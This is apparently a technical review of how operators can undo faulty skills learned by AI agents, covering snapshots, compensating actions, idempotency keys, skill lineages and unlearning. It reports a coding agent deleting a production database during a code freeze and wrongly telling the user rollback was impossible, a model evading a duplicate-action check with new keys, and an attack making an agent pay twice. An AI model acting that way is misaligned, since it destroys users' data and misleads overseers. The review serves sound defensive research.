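No one knows in advance how long an error will go undetected, so *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) treats the delay as random and calculates how far apart the snapshots should be to keep the risk of losing the last clean one below a chosen limit. Skill files are mostly short text, so keeping many more snapshots is probably easier for a skill library.

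An operator can have a clean snapshot without knowing which one it is. *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015) describes this problem for numerical programs and recommends checking the data regularly to catch errors before the program saves them. The check can be a calculation for a numerical program, but checking an agent's skills requires a set of tests, which have the weaknesses described above.

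### What it costs to find and use a snapshot

Suppose the agent wrote 20 skills in the ten days, and 18 of them are sound. Restoring the day-0 snapshot removes all 20. If the library had grown as much as the one Shang and colleagues tested, the restore would remove 144 skills. The agent can relearn some of them by repeating the work, but it may have learned others from user corrections that nobody will think to repeat.

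Before restoring an earlier state, the operator can save a copy of the current one, then bring the sound skills back one at a time. Hermes saves this copy automatically before it restores a skill library. The operator still has to decide which skills are sound, which the restore was supposed to make unnecessary. Copying skills back is easier when each change is saved separately, as in the system in *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026), which saves every change to a skill as its own entry in Git. Later changes can still depend on earlier ones, because the agent sees the updated library when it proposes the next change.

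A more recent snapshot would preserve more of the learning, provided it is free of the fault. An operator who knows what the fault is can check this easily. For the date skill, the operator need only look for the file in each snapshot, or start the agent from the snapshot and give it a notice dated 03/04.

It gets expensive if the operator only knows that the agent has become worse overall. Suppose a good snapshot completes 62% of tasks and a bad one 50%, roughly the size of the loss that Shang and colleagues measured. The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference between two equally good snapshots. The standard formula for the number of independent trials of each snapshot is

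$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level (two-sided) and 80% power. With $p_1 = 0.62$ and $p_2 = 0.50$, the formula gives about 265 trials of each snapshot. Detecting a difference half as large, 56% against 50%, takes about 1,080 trials of each. Running both snapshots on the same tasks and comparing them task by task can reduce the number of trials needed.

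Suppose the operator has ten nightly snapshots and wants the latest good one. If the agent became worse at one particular moment rather than gradually, the operator can find that moment by starting with the middle snapshot and halving the range after each comparison with the current state. This takes up to four comparisons, or 1,325 trials if the operator runs 265 on the current state and 265 on each snapshot tested. Each comparison has a 20% chance of missing a real difference, so the search can easily end on the wrong snapshot.

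Using far fewer trials doesn't work when the differences are small. Zeng and colleagues tested automatic methods for choosing the better of two skills from a pool of 100. With one run per skill on each of 11 tasks, choosing by test results was right 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Language models acting as judges did no better. The method in *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) stops revising a skill once it passes, but the researchers then run the finished skill again because one pass is only one sample.

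Larger differences take fewer runs to detect. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), detecting a difference of 1 percentage point takes about 36 runs of a whole benchmark, detecting 2 points takes about 9 runs, and a single run may be enough to detect 10 points. These figures are consistent with the 265 trials above because each run includes many tasks.

Lehmann and Vahdati saved 81 versions of their game-playing harnesses and evaluated each one once on 25 games, playing 2,025 games in total. Ten evaluations per version would have required 20,250. The single evaluations were still somewhat useful for choosing a version. When they chose the one with the best score on the five practice games, the average gain on the other twenty games was 4.53 points, compared with 2.80 for always taking the latest version.

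For the date skill, a restore is probably not worth it. The operator already knows which file is wrong, and restoring the only clean snapshot would discard all ten days of learning. Restoring makes more sense soon after a large automatic change, such as a merge of many skills, when there is little new learning to lose and finding the bad entry by hand would take a long time.

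## Outputs, actions and decisions already made

Neither removing the date skill nor restoring the day-0 snapshot changes the mistaken reminders, the wrong payment dates or customer A's shorter credit terms, because they all lie outside the agent's recovery boundary. The operator can correct some of these with further work, but a careless rollback can make them worse.

### The output commit problem

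Engineers met this problem long before AI agents, in networked computers that restart from saved states after a crash. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the examples of a printer, which can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has paid out. If the bank's computer restarts from a state saved before the withdrawal, the customer has the cash but the account shows the old balance.

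The solution is to delay each output until the system can return to the state it is sending from, whatever fails later. The survey calls this requirement the *output commit problem* and traces the term to work from 1985. The system can save a snapshot before each output, or it can save a log of every unpredictable event, such as an incoming message, and after a failure replay the events in the same order from an older snapshot.

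After a crash, this restores the system to a state that matches what it has already sent. An operator rolling back a bad skill instead wants a state from before the skill did anything. The agent's state then no longer matches what customers have received, and only further action outside the agent can deal with the difference.

### Which effects an operator can undo

An external effect is *reversible* if a later action can put things back as they were with no significant loss. It is *compensable* if a new action can offset it but leaves some loss or a trace, and *irreversible* if nothing can offset it. *Atomix* (2026), which describes a system for managing agents' tool calls, includes a travel booking with all three kinds of effect. The agent can get a refund for a flight hold and cancel a hotel room for a fee, but it can't take back the confirmation email.

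An effect can become harder to undo over time. A company can sometimes recall an unopened email within its own mail system, but as Vanlightly points out in *Remediation*, a recipient who has read a message can't unread it. A mistaken refund is easy to cancel while the bank is processing it. Once it has settled, the company has to ask the customer to send the money back, and the customer may refuse. A deleted file can be restored as long as a backup exists, so an agent that deletes the backup also makes its other deletions permanent.

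For the date skill, the operator's options look like this:

| Effect | What the operator can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dates in the payment records | Enter the correct dates from the original notices | Anything people or programs did with the wrong dates |
| Shorter credit terms for customer A | Put back the old terms | Orders that A has placed elsewhere |
| Reminders to five customers | Send an apology | Both messages, and some annoyance |

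An apology probably offsets most of the harm from a mistaken reminder, but it does much less for an email that reveals someone's personal data. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) treats compensating for irreversible payments, messages and disclosures as weaker than preventing them.

The idea of compensation comes from databases. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all, and a long one can keep other users waiting for the same records. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, $T_1, \dots, T_n$, which they called a saga. Each step $T_i$ has a compensating transaction $C_i$. If the saga fails after step $j$, the database runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

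$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

Other users can read and change the data between a saga's steps, so undoing the saga may not restore the original state. If a saga books the last hotel room and then cancels it, a traveler who saw "no rooms" in the meantime may have already gone elsewhere. Someone also has to write each compensating transaction $C_i$, because the database cannot determine that a refund offsets a payment.

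Agents have already caused damage that was hard to undo. Vanlightly describes a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database during a code freeze and told the user that a rollback was impossible. The user tried one anyway and recovered the data. In another case, Google's Gemini CLI tried to create a folder, didn't detect the failure, and lost the user's files by moving them to the missing folder. Vanlightly traces neither incident to a skill or memory that the agent had learned earlier, so they show what agents can damage but aren't evidence of harm from learned entries. The 95 failed benchmark runs that Wang and colleagues examined don't provide that evidence either, because none of them changed a shared or third-party system.

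### How a rollback can lose or repeat an action

A restore can add to the harm if the agent's only record of an action is in the state that the restore replaces. Wu and colleagues call this an *unrecorded external effect*, the fifth of their ways in which a restored agent can fail to fit its surroundings. It has two possible consequences:

- The effect becomes an orphan. Suppose an agent asks a cloud provider for a new access credential and crashes before noting its identifier. The restored agent asks again and manages only the second credential, while the first stays valid and nobody keeps track of it.
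- The agent repeats the effect. If it has no record of a payment, the payment still looks like the next thing to do.

If the company restores the day-0 snapshot and that snapshot includes the list of sent reminders, the operator loses the names of the five customers who should get an apology. The agent also treats ten days of notices as new and may send a second reminder to customers who really were late. Reverting only the date skill avoids both problems because it leaves the list in place.

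Wu and colleagues found unrecorded effects in 40 of their 1,735 test runs (2.3%), making this the rarest of the five failures. Few of the tasks involved outside services, so the rate would probably be higher for agents that frequently send payments and messages. The researchers built an attack on LangGraph in which an agent paid the same invoice twice under one approval. LangGraph saved the approval, and the agent made the payment and requested the receipt from a server the attacker controlled. The server returned an error, so LangGraph never recorded the step as complete. It resumed from the saved approval, and the agent paid again.

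A crash between an action and the saving of its record can cause an error whichever comes first. If the agent acts first and crashes before the system saves the record, the restored agent repeats the action. If the system saves the record first and the agent crashes before acting, the restored agent skips it. Wu and colleagues tried both orders on 96 workflows with payments, messages and changes to online resources, and forced a failure between the two steps each time. The result was wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted first and in 93 when the system saved the record first.

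### Why services accept the repeated request

Many online services can recognize a repeated request by its *idempotency key*, a unique identifier that the sender attaches. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result and does nothing more. According to *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a sender that repeats a request with the same key until it gets an answer will cause exactly one effect, even if the first request arrived late or was only half finished. This works only if the sender reuses the key and the service honors it and can resume interrupted work.

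After a restore, an agent may well repeat a request with a different identifier. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank that rejected transfers with a repeated identifier. The agent was Claude Code running the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, and its snapshot was taken just before the transfer. In all ten trials with a restore, the bank made the transfer twice, because the restored agent wrote a new identifier and the bank treated the request as a new transfer. The ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates.

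A result of ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as about 69% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval), and the researchers tested only one model, with simulated services. The mechanism probably applies more widely, since a restore removes any identifier that the agent made up after the snapshot. Turning off the random sampling of the model's words doesn't guarantee the same request, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text. Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found that none guarantees a tool call takes effect exactly once.

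A restore can also give an agent back a permission it has already used. In a second test, an agent received a single-use approval to delete one customer's data, used it, and had it again after the restore. When the server checked only whether the approval was genuine, the agent used it for a different customer in both attempts. The server refused the reused approval when it kept its own list of used ones.

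Agents also repeat actions even when nothing has been restored. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps by writing blocks of code. If a block fails halfway, the changes it already made remain, and the agent usually rewrites the block and runs it again. In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent then did something harmful. After weighting for how they had sampled the cases, the researchers estimated the rate at 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). In 20 of the 30 harmful cases the agent duplicated an earlier action, in four it deleted something it should have kept, and in six it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Nearly all the cases come from one shopping app, and only 9 of the 200 cases originally sampled used models from 2026, so the rate for current agents could be quite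 different.

Asking the model to manage the keys itself did not help in a small follow-up. Trofimov and Novikov reran 17 cases with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model, which did harm in six cases without keys and in five with them. When they also blocked every change that the model tried to make without a key, it did harm in seven. The model gave repeated actions new keys, and in three instances this got it around a conflict with completed work that the software had reported. The software around the model therefore has to assign the keys, and so also has to decide whether two requests are the same action.

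### A log that the rollback doesn't touch

The most direct remedy is to keep a log of external effects somewhere a restore doesn't overwrite. Zheng and colleagues propose a program, ACRFence, that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call with its arguments. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. If only details such as the identifier or the time have changed, ACRFence returns the old result without repeating the call. If the recipient or the amount has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. It also warns the agent about approvals the agent has already used.

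The researchers haven't implemented or evaluated this remedy. It assumes that every external action goes through the program and that the second model can tell a repeated action from a new one, which is often hard. Trofimov and Novikov calculated what would have happened if software had treated two calls with the same content as the same action. Depending on how strictly it compared the calls, it would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful cases. But in 30 cases it would have matched actions that the task required, such as putting a product back in a cart after emptying it. A payment agent has the same problem, because two identical reminders to one customer can both be correct if they concern different invoices.

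A log can also miss an action if the agent crashes after the action is completed but before it is recorded. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across cloud servers and devices, tested this by crashing an agent just after an outside service had completed the third of six steps. In 24 runs with four recovery methods, the service recorded 174 effects, although six steps per run require only 144. A log stopped the agent from repeating recorded steps, and a stricter version paused at the uncertain step, where someone had to decide whether to try again. Only a service that recognized the repeated request could rule out a duplicate.

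To help trace the effects of a bad skill, the log should also record the reason for each action. Ding and colleagues recommend linking every external effect to the stored records that justified it, so that an operator who later finds a bad record has a limited list of effects to compensate for. In the example, the log would link the five reminders to the date skill if something had recorded which skill the agent was using.

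### Holding actions until something checks them

An action the agent hasn't carried out yet needs no compensation. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds an agent's actions until it can check the task as a whole. Changes to files go into a temporary copy of the workspace, where the agent can read them as if they were real. Messages and other outgoing actions go into an outbox, along with a record of the data the agent used to create them. The system then checks everything against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's policies. It either applies the changes and releases the actions or discards them all.

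Checking an agent's steps together can reveal problems that no single step shows. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a password-like key, summarizes the log, and sends the summary to a team chat. Each step is routine, but the sequence can leak the key.

In 45 test workflows, an ordinary agent carried out the risky action every time. Checks modeled on existing defenses stopped it in 14, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around risks that Cordon covers, so its perfect score doesn't show how well it would handle other risks. Discarding the temporary changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly in all 15 rollback tests. With Git's restore command, it couldn't continue correctly in any of them, because Git left untracked files behind. Average task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a user approved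 the risky actions, and fell to 23.6 seconds when the user rejected them, because the agent stopped earlier.

Cordon depends on all actions going through it and on its rules being able to detect bad ones. Once it has released an action, the company can only compensate for the effects. Cordon probably wouldn't have stopped the date skill, because a polite reminder with a plausible date breaks no policy. A person who compared each reminder with the customer's notice could have caught the mistake, but nobody suspected the skill for nine days, and a company can't hold its reminders that long. Holding actions works best against mistakes that a check can detect within minutes or hours.

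### Recording how to undo each action

When an action can't be delayed, the system can record a compensation for it as the agent acts. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) lets developers pair an action with its compensation in a tool's description. If a task fails, a fixed program runs the compensations from a log, regardless of what the model had planned. This is probably safer than asking the agent to clean up. In three of the cases Trofimov and Novikov examined, the recovering agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the task began.

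*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines recorded compensations with snapshots of the agent's own machine. A program between the agent and a database saves the affected rows before each change, makes the change, and saves the identifiers of the rows that the agent changed or added. These steps share one transaction, so the database can't make the change without saving the information needed to undo it. On a rollback, Planarian undoes the changes in reverse order by restoring old rows and deleting new ones. It also restores the agent's files and running programs. The agent keeps its conversation and receives a note on what the rollback did, which makes it less likely to forget its earlier attempts.

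This added 3% to the total time on 50 database tasks, even with a snapshot after every request. The researchers replayed recorded requests, so the test did not measure how often an undo succeeds in a live company database.

The method works only if a compensation exists. Planarian rejects a call before it runs if the call can't be compensated, and the prototype handles only commands in SQL, the standard language for databases. An agent that has to send reminders would need a way around these limits. Planarian also depends on nobody else changing the data. If an accountant corrects one of the agent's wrong dates on day 6, a rollback to day 0 on day 10 could overwrite the correction with whatever was in the row before the agent changed it.

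Another problem for a learned skill is that Planarian undoes everything after a certain point. Going back to day 0 would remove all 60 dates from the payment records, including the about 38 that are right. To undo only the damage, the operator has to know which outputs the skill spoiled.

### Made with the skill, or changed by it

By day 10, the agent had used the date skill on 60 notices. All 60 results were *made with* the skill. A result was *changed by* the skill if the agent would have produced something else without it. Let $Y_i(1)$ be the result for notice $i$ with the skill and $Y_i(0)$ the result without it, with everything else the same. The skill changed result $i$ if

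$$Y_i(1) \neq Y_i(0)$$

A record of which tasks loaded the skill is enough to list the results produced with it. It is harder to identify which of those results the skill changed, because $Y_i(0)$, the result task $i$ would have produced without the skill, was never observed.

If the fault follows a simple rule, the operator doesn't need $Y_i(0)$. For the date skill, a short script can pick out the roughly 22 dates that can be read two ways. But few faults follow such a simple rule. If a skill had made the agent slightly too strict in judging late payers, no script could list the decisions it changed.

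The operator can then rerun the tasks without the skill and compare the results. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), the researchers pause a run, continue it from exactly the same state with and without one change, and attribute any difference in the result to that change. They use this method to test whether a recovery step helps an agent, but it works just as well for a skill. They also point out that the average effect is the share of runs the change rescues minus the share it spoils. A skill that fixes ten decisions and ruins ten others has an average effect of zero, so the operator has to compare the decisions one by one.

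A rerun can also reveal what the agent failed to do. If the skill set a due date too late and the customer missed the payment, the agent may not have sent a reminder. The action log would have no entry for that reminder, but a rerun with the correct date would produce it.

The comparison still doesn't show which result is right. Without the skill, the model might still read 03/04 as 4 March. The two results would then match, but the date in the records would be wrong. To correct the records, the operator should rerun the notices with a corrected skill or check them against dates the customers have confirmed.

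One limit on what a rerun can show is that the inputs may have changed. The company probably still has the notices, but the agent also looked at account balances, customer records and its own memory, all of which have since changed. If the operator reruns the decision on customer A's credit terms on day 10, the agent may find the entry "customer A pays late" and shorten the terms again, even though the date skill is gone. A fair rerun needs the inputs as they were at the time of the original decision, without anything that came from the skill.

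Random variation in the model's output is another limit, and it affected about two thirds of the replays by Wu and colleagues. If an agent shortens a borderline customer's terms 80% of the time, with or without the skill, two runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. In 60 such decisions, a skill that had no effect would appear to have changed about 19. Repeating each decision several times with and without the skill reduces the problem, but it gives only probabilities. If the agent shortens the terms in eight of ten runs with the skill and two of ten without it, the skill probably changed the original decision.

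Finally, people have acted on the results. The operator has to do the rerun without sending real messages. The rerun can therefore show that the agent would not have sent customer A a reminder on 5 March, but not how A would have behaved without one. A may have paid early to avoid trouble, or moved its orders to another supplier after the company shortened its terms. Once the rerun departs from what happened, every later customer reply in it is a guess. The operator can still use the rerun to find the first wrong decision in each case, but then has to ask the people affected what they did next.

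## Skills and lessons derived from the reverted one

After the revert on day 10, the entry "customer A pays late" and the credit skill are still in the agent's store. The operator can delete them in seconds once someone has identified them, but nothing in their text shows that they came from the date skill.

### How a new entry takes over an old fault

A search for text similar to the original can often find copies, even after some rewording. It can miss derived entries because they have their own wording and may be about a different subject.

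The old entry can be in the model's context while the model writes the new one. For example, if the date skill is in context when the agent writes a skill for listing overdue accounts, the new skill may treat the dates in the payment records as correct without mentioning how they were read.

The old entry can also act through the record of the agent's work. "Customer A pays late" probably arose this way. The record contained a due date of 4 March and no payment, and a model that distilled this record could have written the entry without ever seeing the date skill. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. They distinguish it from propagation, in which the agent retrieves the old entry and acts on it again. For a single act of distilling, they split the probability of a faulty descendant into three factors:

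$$P(\text{a faulty entry follows from a faulty one and is stored}) = q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the distilled records include a run with a faulty entry in context, $\alpha$ is the probability that the new entry is then faulty too, and $\eta$ is the probability that the system stores it. An operator who leaves out every run that used the bad skill sets $q$ to zero, and a check that rejects every faulty entry sets $\eta$ to zero. The factor $\alpha$ doesn't measure how often the old faulty entry causes the new fault, because some of the new entries would have been faulty anyway.

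A wrong lesson can also create evidence that seems to support it. With shorter credit terms, a payment from customer A that used to be on time now counts as late, and the next account summary appears to confirm the entry. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes the opposite case, in which an agent wrongly concludes that a certain call to an online service always fails, stops making it, and so never finds out that it works.

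*Honest Lying* (2026) found that agents kept repeating their own lessons. The agents wrote a reflection after each failed attempt and read it before the next attempt. In 16 simulated household environments where the reflections had stopped changing, none of the 121 reflections mentioned the object the agent was supposed to find.

Some errors fade without repair, but others persist. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) followed planted errors through long conversations with two small models. Errors about the user's preferences lasted longest in one model, and errors in plans lasted longest in the other. Errors about constraints, decisions and the user's profile generally faded faster or fluctuated. In *MemDoctor* (2026), 80% of the distorted values that researchers inserted were still in memory at the end of a dialogue. When a model reviewed these cases without feedback on the answers, it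 found nothing wrong in two thirds of them, so an operator can't rely on the agent to notice an inherited error.

### The skill-contamination experiment

Shang and colleagues measured how much performance an operator can recover by removing bad skills and the skills derived from them. They tested an agent on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of difficult command-line tasks that a program grades. They measured success by running each task three times. The agent began with three hand-written skills and a success rate of 46%. Over five rounds, it wrote new skills from its own runs and kept all of them. A second version of the agent checked new skills before using them.

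| Round | Skills without checks | Success | Skills with checks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

Without checks, the success rate peaked at 62.3% in round 3 and fell to 50.0% in round 5. Removing eight harmful source skills from the round-5 library raised it to 51.7%. In another test, the researchers removed the eight skills and the skills derived from them, which raised it to 56.7%, still 5.6 points below the peak. They identified the derived skills using a record of each skill's sources, which existing libraries don't keep.

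One of the faulty skills was for resolving conflicts in Git. The agent wrote it in round 3, and in round 4 it wrote two more skills based on it, for merging and for rebasing (two ways of combining changes to code). Both remained after the researchers removed the original skill, and the agent still failed 4 of the 7 Git tasks in a separate test set. Without the agent's results on those tasks with all three skills removed, it's unclear how many of the failures the two remaining skills caused.

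The paper states the general claim as an inequality. Let $R(M)$ be the success rate with library $M$, and let $\text{desc}(s)$ be the skills that the agent wrote with skill $s$ in its context, directly or through other skills. Then

$$R(M \setminus \{s\}) < R\big(M \setminus (\{s\} \cup \text{desc}(s))\big)$$

where the backslash means "without". Removing only the source thus gives a lower success rate than removing the source and its lineage. According to the paper, this holds whenever at least one descendant inherited the flaw.

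That condition is too weak because a lineage can contain sound skills as well as flawed ones, and deleting the sound ones can do more harm than deleting the flawed ones does good. If the agent always has its whole library in context, as in this experiment, every later skill counts as a descendant of every earlier one. Deleting the complete lineage of a skill from round 1 would therefore delete everything the agent learned in rounds 2 to 5. The inequality is certain to hold only if the descendants, taken together, do more harm than good. An operator would do better to examine each descendant and remove only the source and the descendants that inherited its fault.

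### Whether the loss is irreversible

In Shang and colleagues' setup, an unchecked library only grows, so the round-5 library still includes all 105 skills from round 3. An operator who deletes the 74 skills added since then has the round-3 library again, and its success rate would be 62.3%, apart from random variation between runs. This is a counterexample to their conclusion that the contamination is "structurally irreversible" and that no later operation can bring back the earlier performance.

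Restoring the library would discard every skill from rounds 4 and 5, good or bad, but keep the faulty Git skill, which the agent wrote in round 3. The operator would have to remove that skill before the agent resumed learning, or the agent could derive the same kind of skills from it again.

The sizes of the recoveries are uncertain too. The 95% confidence intervals around the success rates are about 30 points wide. With 150 runs per measurement, the 1.7 points recovered by removing the sources correspond to two or three runs, and the whole 12.3-point drop to about 18. A repeat of the experiment could easily find that removing the sources recovers nothing, or several times as much. The paper also reports that removing the sources recovered 17% of the loss, but that percentage comes from rounded figures (2 of 12 points), and the unrounded figures give 14%.

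The researchers acknowledge that comparisons between single rounds are weak, so they rely on the trend across rounds. Success rose in every round with checks, but rose and then fell without them. They argue that chance variation across 50 tasks could not produce this difference. But the paper reports only one five-round run of each method, and an agent that started again might write different skills and peak in a different round. Several independent runs would show how often the decline happens.

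The 5.6 points that stayed lost could also have causes other than permanent damage. The library may have contained harmful skills outside the eight lineages, or sound skills that gave conflicting advice. Or 179 skills may be too many for the agent to use well. Deleting the same number of later skills at random would help separate the effect of inherited faults from that of library size.

The experiment does support a limit on selective removal. An operator who removes only the known bad skills may recover little of the lost performance, and even a complete record of those skills' descendants may not be enough. *SkillFlow* (2026) also found that incorrect early skills can keep lowering an agent's later performance. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou are more cautious about the consequences of deletion. Deleting only the parent leaves its descendants and the old run records in place, but the operator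 can delete descendants too, and the remaining influence "need not be irreversible".

A contaminated library can still be better than none. After its decline, the unchecked agent solved 50% of the tasks, against 46% with only the hand-written skills. On 200 shorter tasks, each asking for a single command, the figures were 65.5% and 57.5%. Finding several bad skills is therefore not enough reason to discard the whole library.

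### Checking skills before the agent uses them

Shang and colleagues conclude that a system has to check skills before they enter the agent's context, because a skill rejected at that point can't influence later ones. In their design, a new skill must pass three tests. A program checks its format. The agent then works on 14 reserved tasks with and without the skill, and the skill fails if it lowers the success rate. Finally, a language model checks for invented facts, unsafe advice and contradictions with existing skills.

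Skills that pass can still conflict with each other, so the system builds the library one skill at a time. It adds a skill only if the agent does better on the reserved tasks when using it together with the skills already in the library.

With these checks, the agent had 37 skills and a success rate of 72%. The rate fell to 62% without the test on reserved tasks, 64% without the joint selection, 68% without the language model's review, and 70% without the format check.

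The 72% comes from the 50 tasks the agent had learned from. On 25 other tasks, the agent succeeded 44% of the time with the checked library and 32% with the hand-written skills. On the 200 single-command tasks, it solved 69.0% with the checked library, 3.5 points more than with the unchecked one. That gap was 22 points on the original tasks. Checking seems to help, but the benefit may be much smaller on new tasks than the main result suggests.

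Checking skills before storing them is also more common than the paper implies. Badhe and colleagues list systems that test new skills in an isolated environment, ask a second language model to review them, translate them into formal rules for automatic checking, or wait for a person's approval. Voyager, for example, tests whether a skill completes its task before storing it. Shang and colleagues reply that this test doesn't show whether the skill harms performance on other tasks.

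A small test can easily miss a harmful skill. Suppose a bad skill lowers the agent's true success rate from 60% to 55%, and the system runs each of the 14 reserved tasks three times with the skill and three times without it. If the runs are independent, the skill passes about 36% of the time. The test also rejects a skill with no effect about 46% of the time. Testing 35 new skills this way takes 2,940 agent runs, or about 1,500 if all the tests share one set of runs without the new skills. These runs require language-model calls because the agent is itself a language model, although the paper lists the test as requiring none.

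*SkillCycle* (2026) accepted only two of ten proposed changes to a skill library. It rejected one because it turned six successes into failures while turning only three failures into successes. Even the accepted changes can harm individual runs. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) notes that a regression test covers only the tasks in the test set. Systems that judge a skill by its results in use can admit a harmful one before they have enough evidence, so some now admit skills provisionally and can demote them later.

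The date skill might well have passed, since the agent may misread the same dates without it. A test with known dates would catch the mistake, but someone has to think to include one. Checks can reduce the number of bad skills and descendants, but the operator still needs a way to repair the library.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose an agent that keeps the records of its runs but stores no lessons distilled from them. It writes guidance for the current task when that seems useful and discards the guidance afterwards. In four comparisons, discarding the guidance gave success rates 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points higher than storing it. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, the method averaged 59.9%, compared with 49.0% for an agent that stored only its lessons.

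This design stores no lessons, so the operator has none to revert and no later lesson can build directly on an earlier one. A mistake can still pass from one task to the next through the run records. Nobody can approve the guidance in advance, because the agent writes it during the task.

### Lessons in the model's weights

Some developers train a skill into the model's weights so that the agent can use it without loading the file. In a common method, the model first solves tasks with the skill $s$ in its context $c$. The developer keeps the successful runs $y$ and trains the model to produce them without the skill:

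$$y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c, s), \qquad \text{then minimize } -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid c)$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the new ones. Deleting the skill file after this training doesn't remove what the model learned from it. *SIRI* (2026) discards the whole skill collection once training is complete. *FailForge* (2026) removes the skill's text from the training examples so that the model has to encode the procedure instead of relying on a visible hint.

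Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, found that models trained to internalize skills often referred to the missing skill text, for example by citing "the task guidance" when they had received none. They did so in 12.2% to 46.0% of test runs, depending on the model and benchmark. When the researchers excluded such sentences from training, the references fell from 46.0% to 3.4% of runs for one model on a simulated shopping benchmark, with no loss of task success. An operator who sees no mention of a skill therefore can't conclude that the model has stopped following it.

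Liu and colleagues trained useful skills into their models, but a faulty skill could be trained in the same way if its runs counted as successes. Nobody had marked any of the date skill's 60 runs as a failure until day 10. If the company had trained a model on those runs before day 10, deleting the skill's file would not have removed the month-first rule from the model.

How easily a developer can undo such training depends on where the new weights are. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) trains skills into adapters, small sets of extra weights that the software can load or leave out. If the faulty skill has its own adapter, the operator can switch it off almost as easily as deleting a file. If the training changed the main weights, the developer can restore a version saved before the training, but this also discards everything the model has learned since.

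Another option is *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove the influence of selected training data while keeping the model's other abilities. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give the strictest standard. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the training process, $D$ the training data and $D_f$ the part to forget. An unlearning method $\mathcal{U}$ is exact if

$$\mathcal{U}(\theta, D_f) \overset{d}{=} \mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_f)$$

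Because training involves chance, the equation uses $\overset{d}{=}$, which means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. The repaired model should be indistinguishable from one that never trained on the bad data. A model that has only learned to refuse certain questions doesn't meet this standard, because the knowledge may still be recoverable.

### Repairing stored entries and weights together

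Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested an agent that held outdated material in both its stored entries and its weights. They used a 7-billion-parameter model with an adapter trained on recorded tool use, then withdrew some of the material behind its skills. Their system removes from use all stored entries derived from the withdrawn material and rebuilds those it can. For the weights, they used LUNE, an unlearning method that trains the model further with examples of what it should no longer produce.

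They measured stale use (the share of later action records that used withdrawn information) and suppression (a score for how far the model had stopped reproducing the withdrawn material).

| Repair | Stale use | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.7% |
| Stored entries only | 0% | 12.5% |
| Weights only | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Both | 0% | 86.4% |

Repairing the stored entries barely changed the model, and repairing the model left most of the outdated entries in use, so an operator with both problems has to make both repairs.

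The system guarantees the stale-use figure of 0% by blocking every affected entry, provided its records of which entries were derived from which are complete. The model itself could still reproduce most of the withdrawn material, as the suppression score of 12.5% shows, so the 0% figure doesn't mean that the old material had stopped influencing the agent. Even full retraining on the remaining data scored only 91.8% on suppression, and it took 8.4 times as much computing time as LUNE. After repair with LUNE, 84.9% of the trained skills passed the researchers' checks. The paper doesn't claim to erase the material from the weights completely.

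Zhao and colleagues also compared ways of checking repaired entries. When they checked only the format, 88.6% of faulty replacements passed, and when they checked only task performance, 29.8% passed. None passed the full set of checks, but a replacement that does pass can still be wrong in a situation the checks don't cover.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, also found that removal worked best when it covered both the agent's memory and the model's weights. They tried to make a medical agent forget 100 exam questions, of which it originally answered 89.3% correctly. Its accuracy fell to 85.7% after they removed the questions from memory, 74.3% after unlearning in the weights, and 73.0% after both. They warn that either one can restore what the other has lost. For example, a model can write what it still knows back into memory.

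A lower score doesn't necessarily mean more complete forgetting. After both repairs, the agent correctly answered 92.5% of comparable questions it had never seen, and a model that had never seen the 100 questions would probably do about as well on them. The drop to 73.0% on those 100 questions therefore looks more like suppression of the right answers than a return to the state before training.

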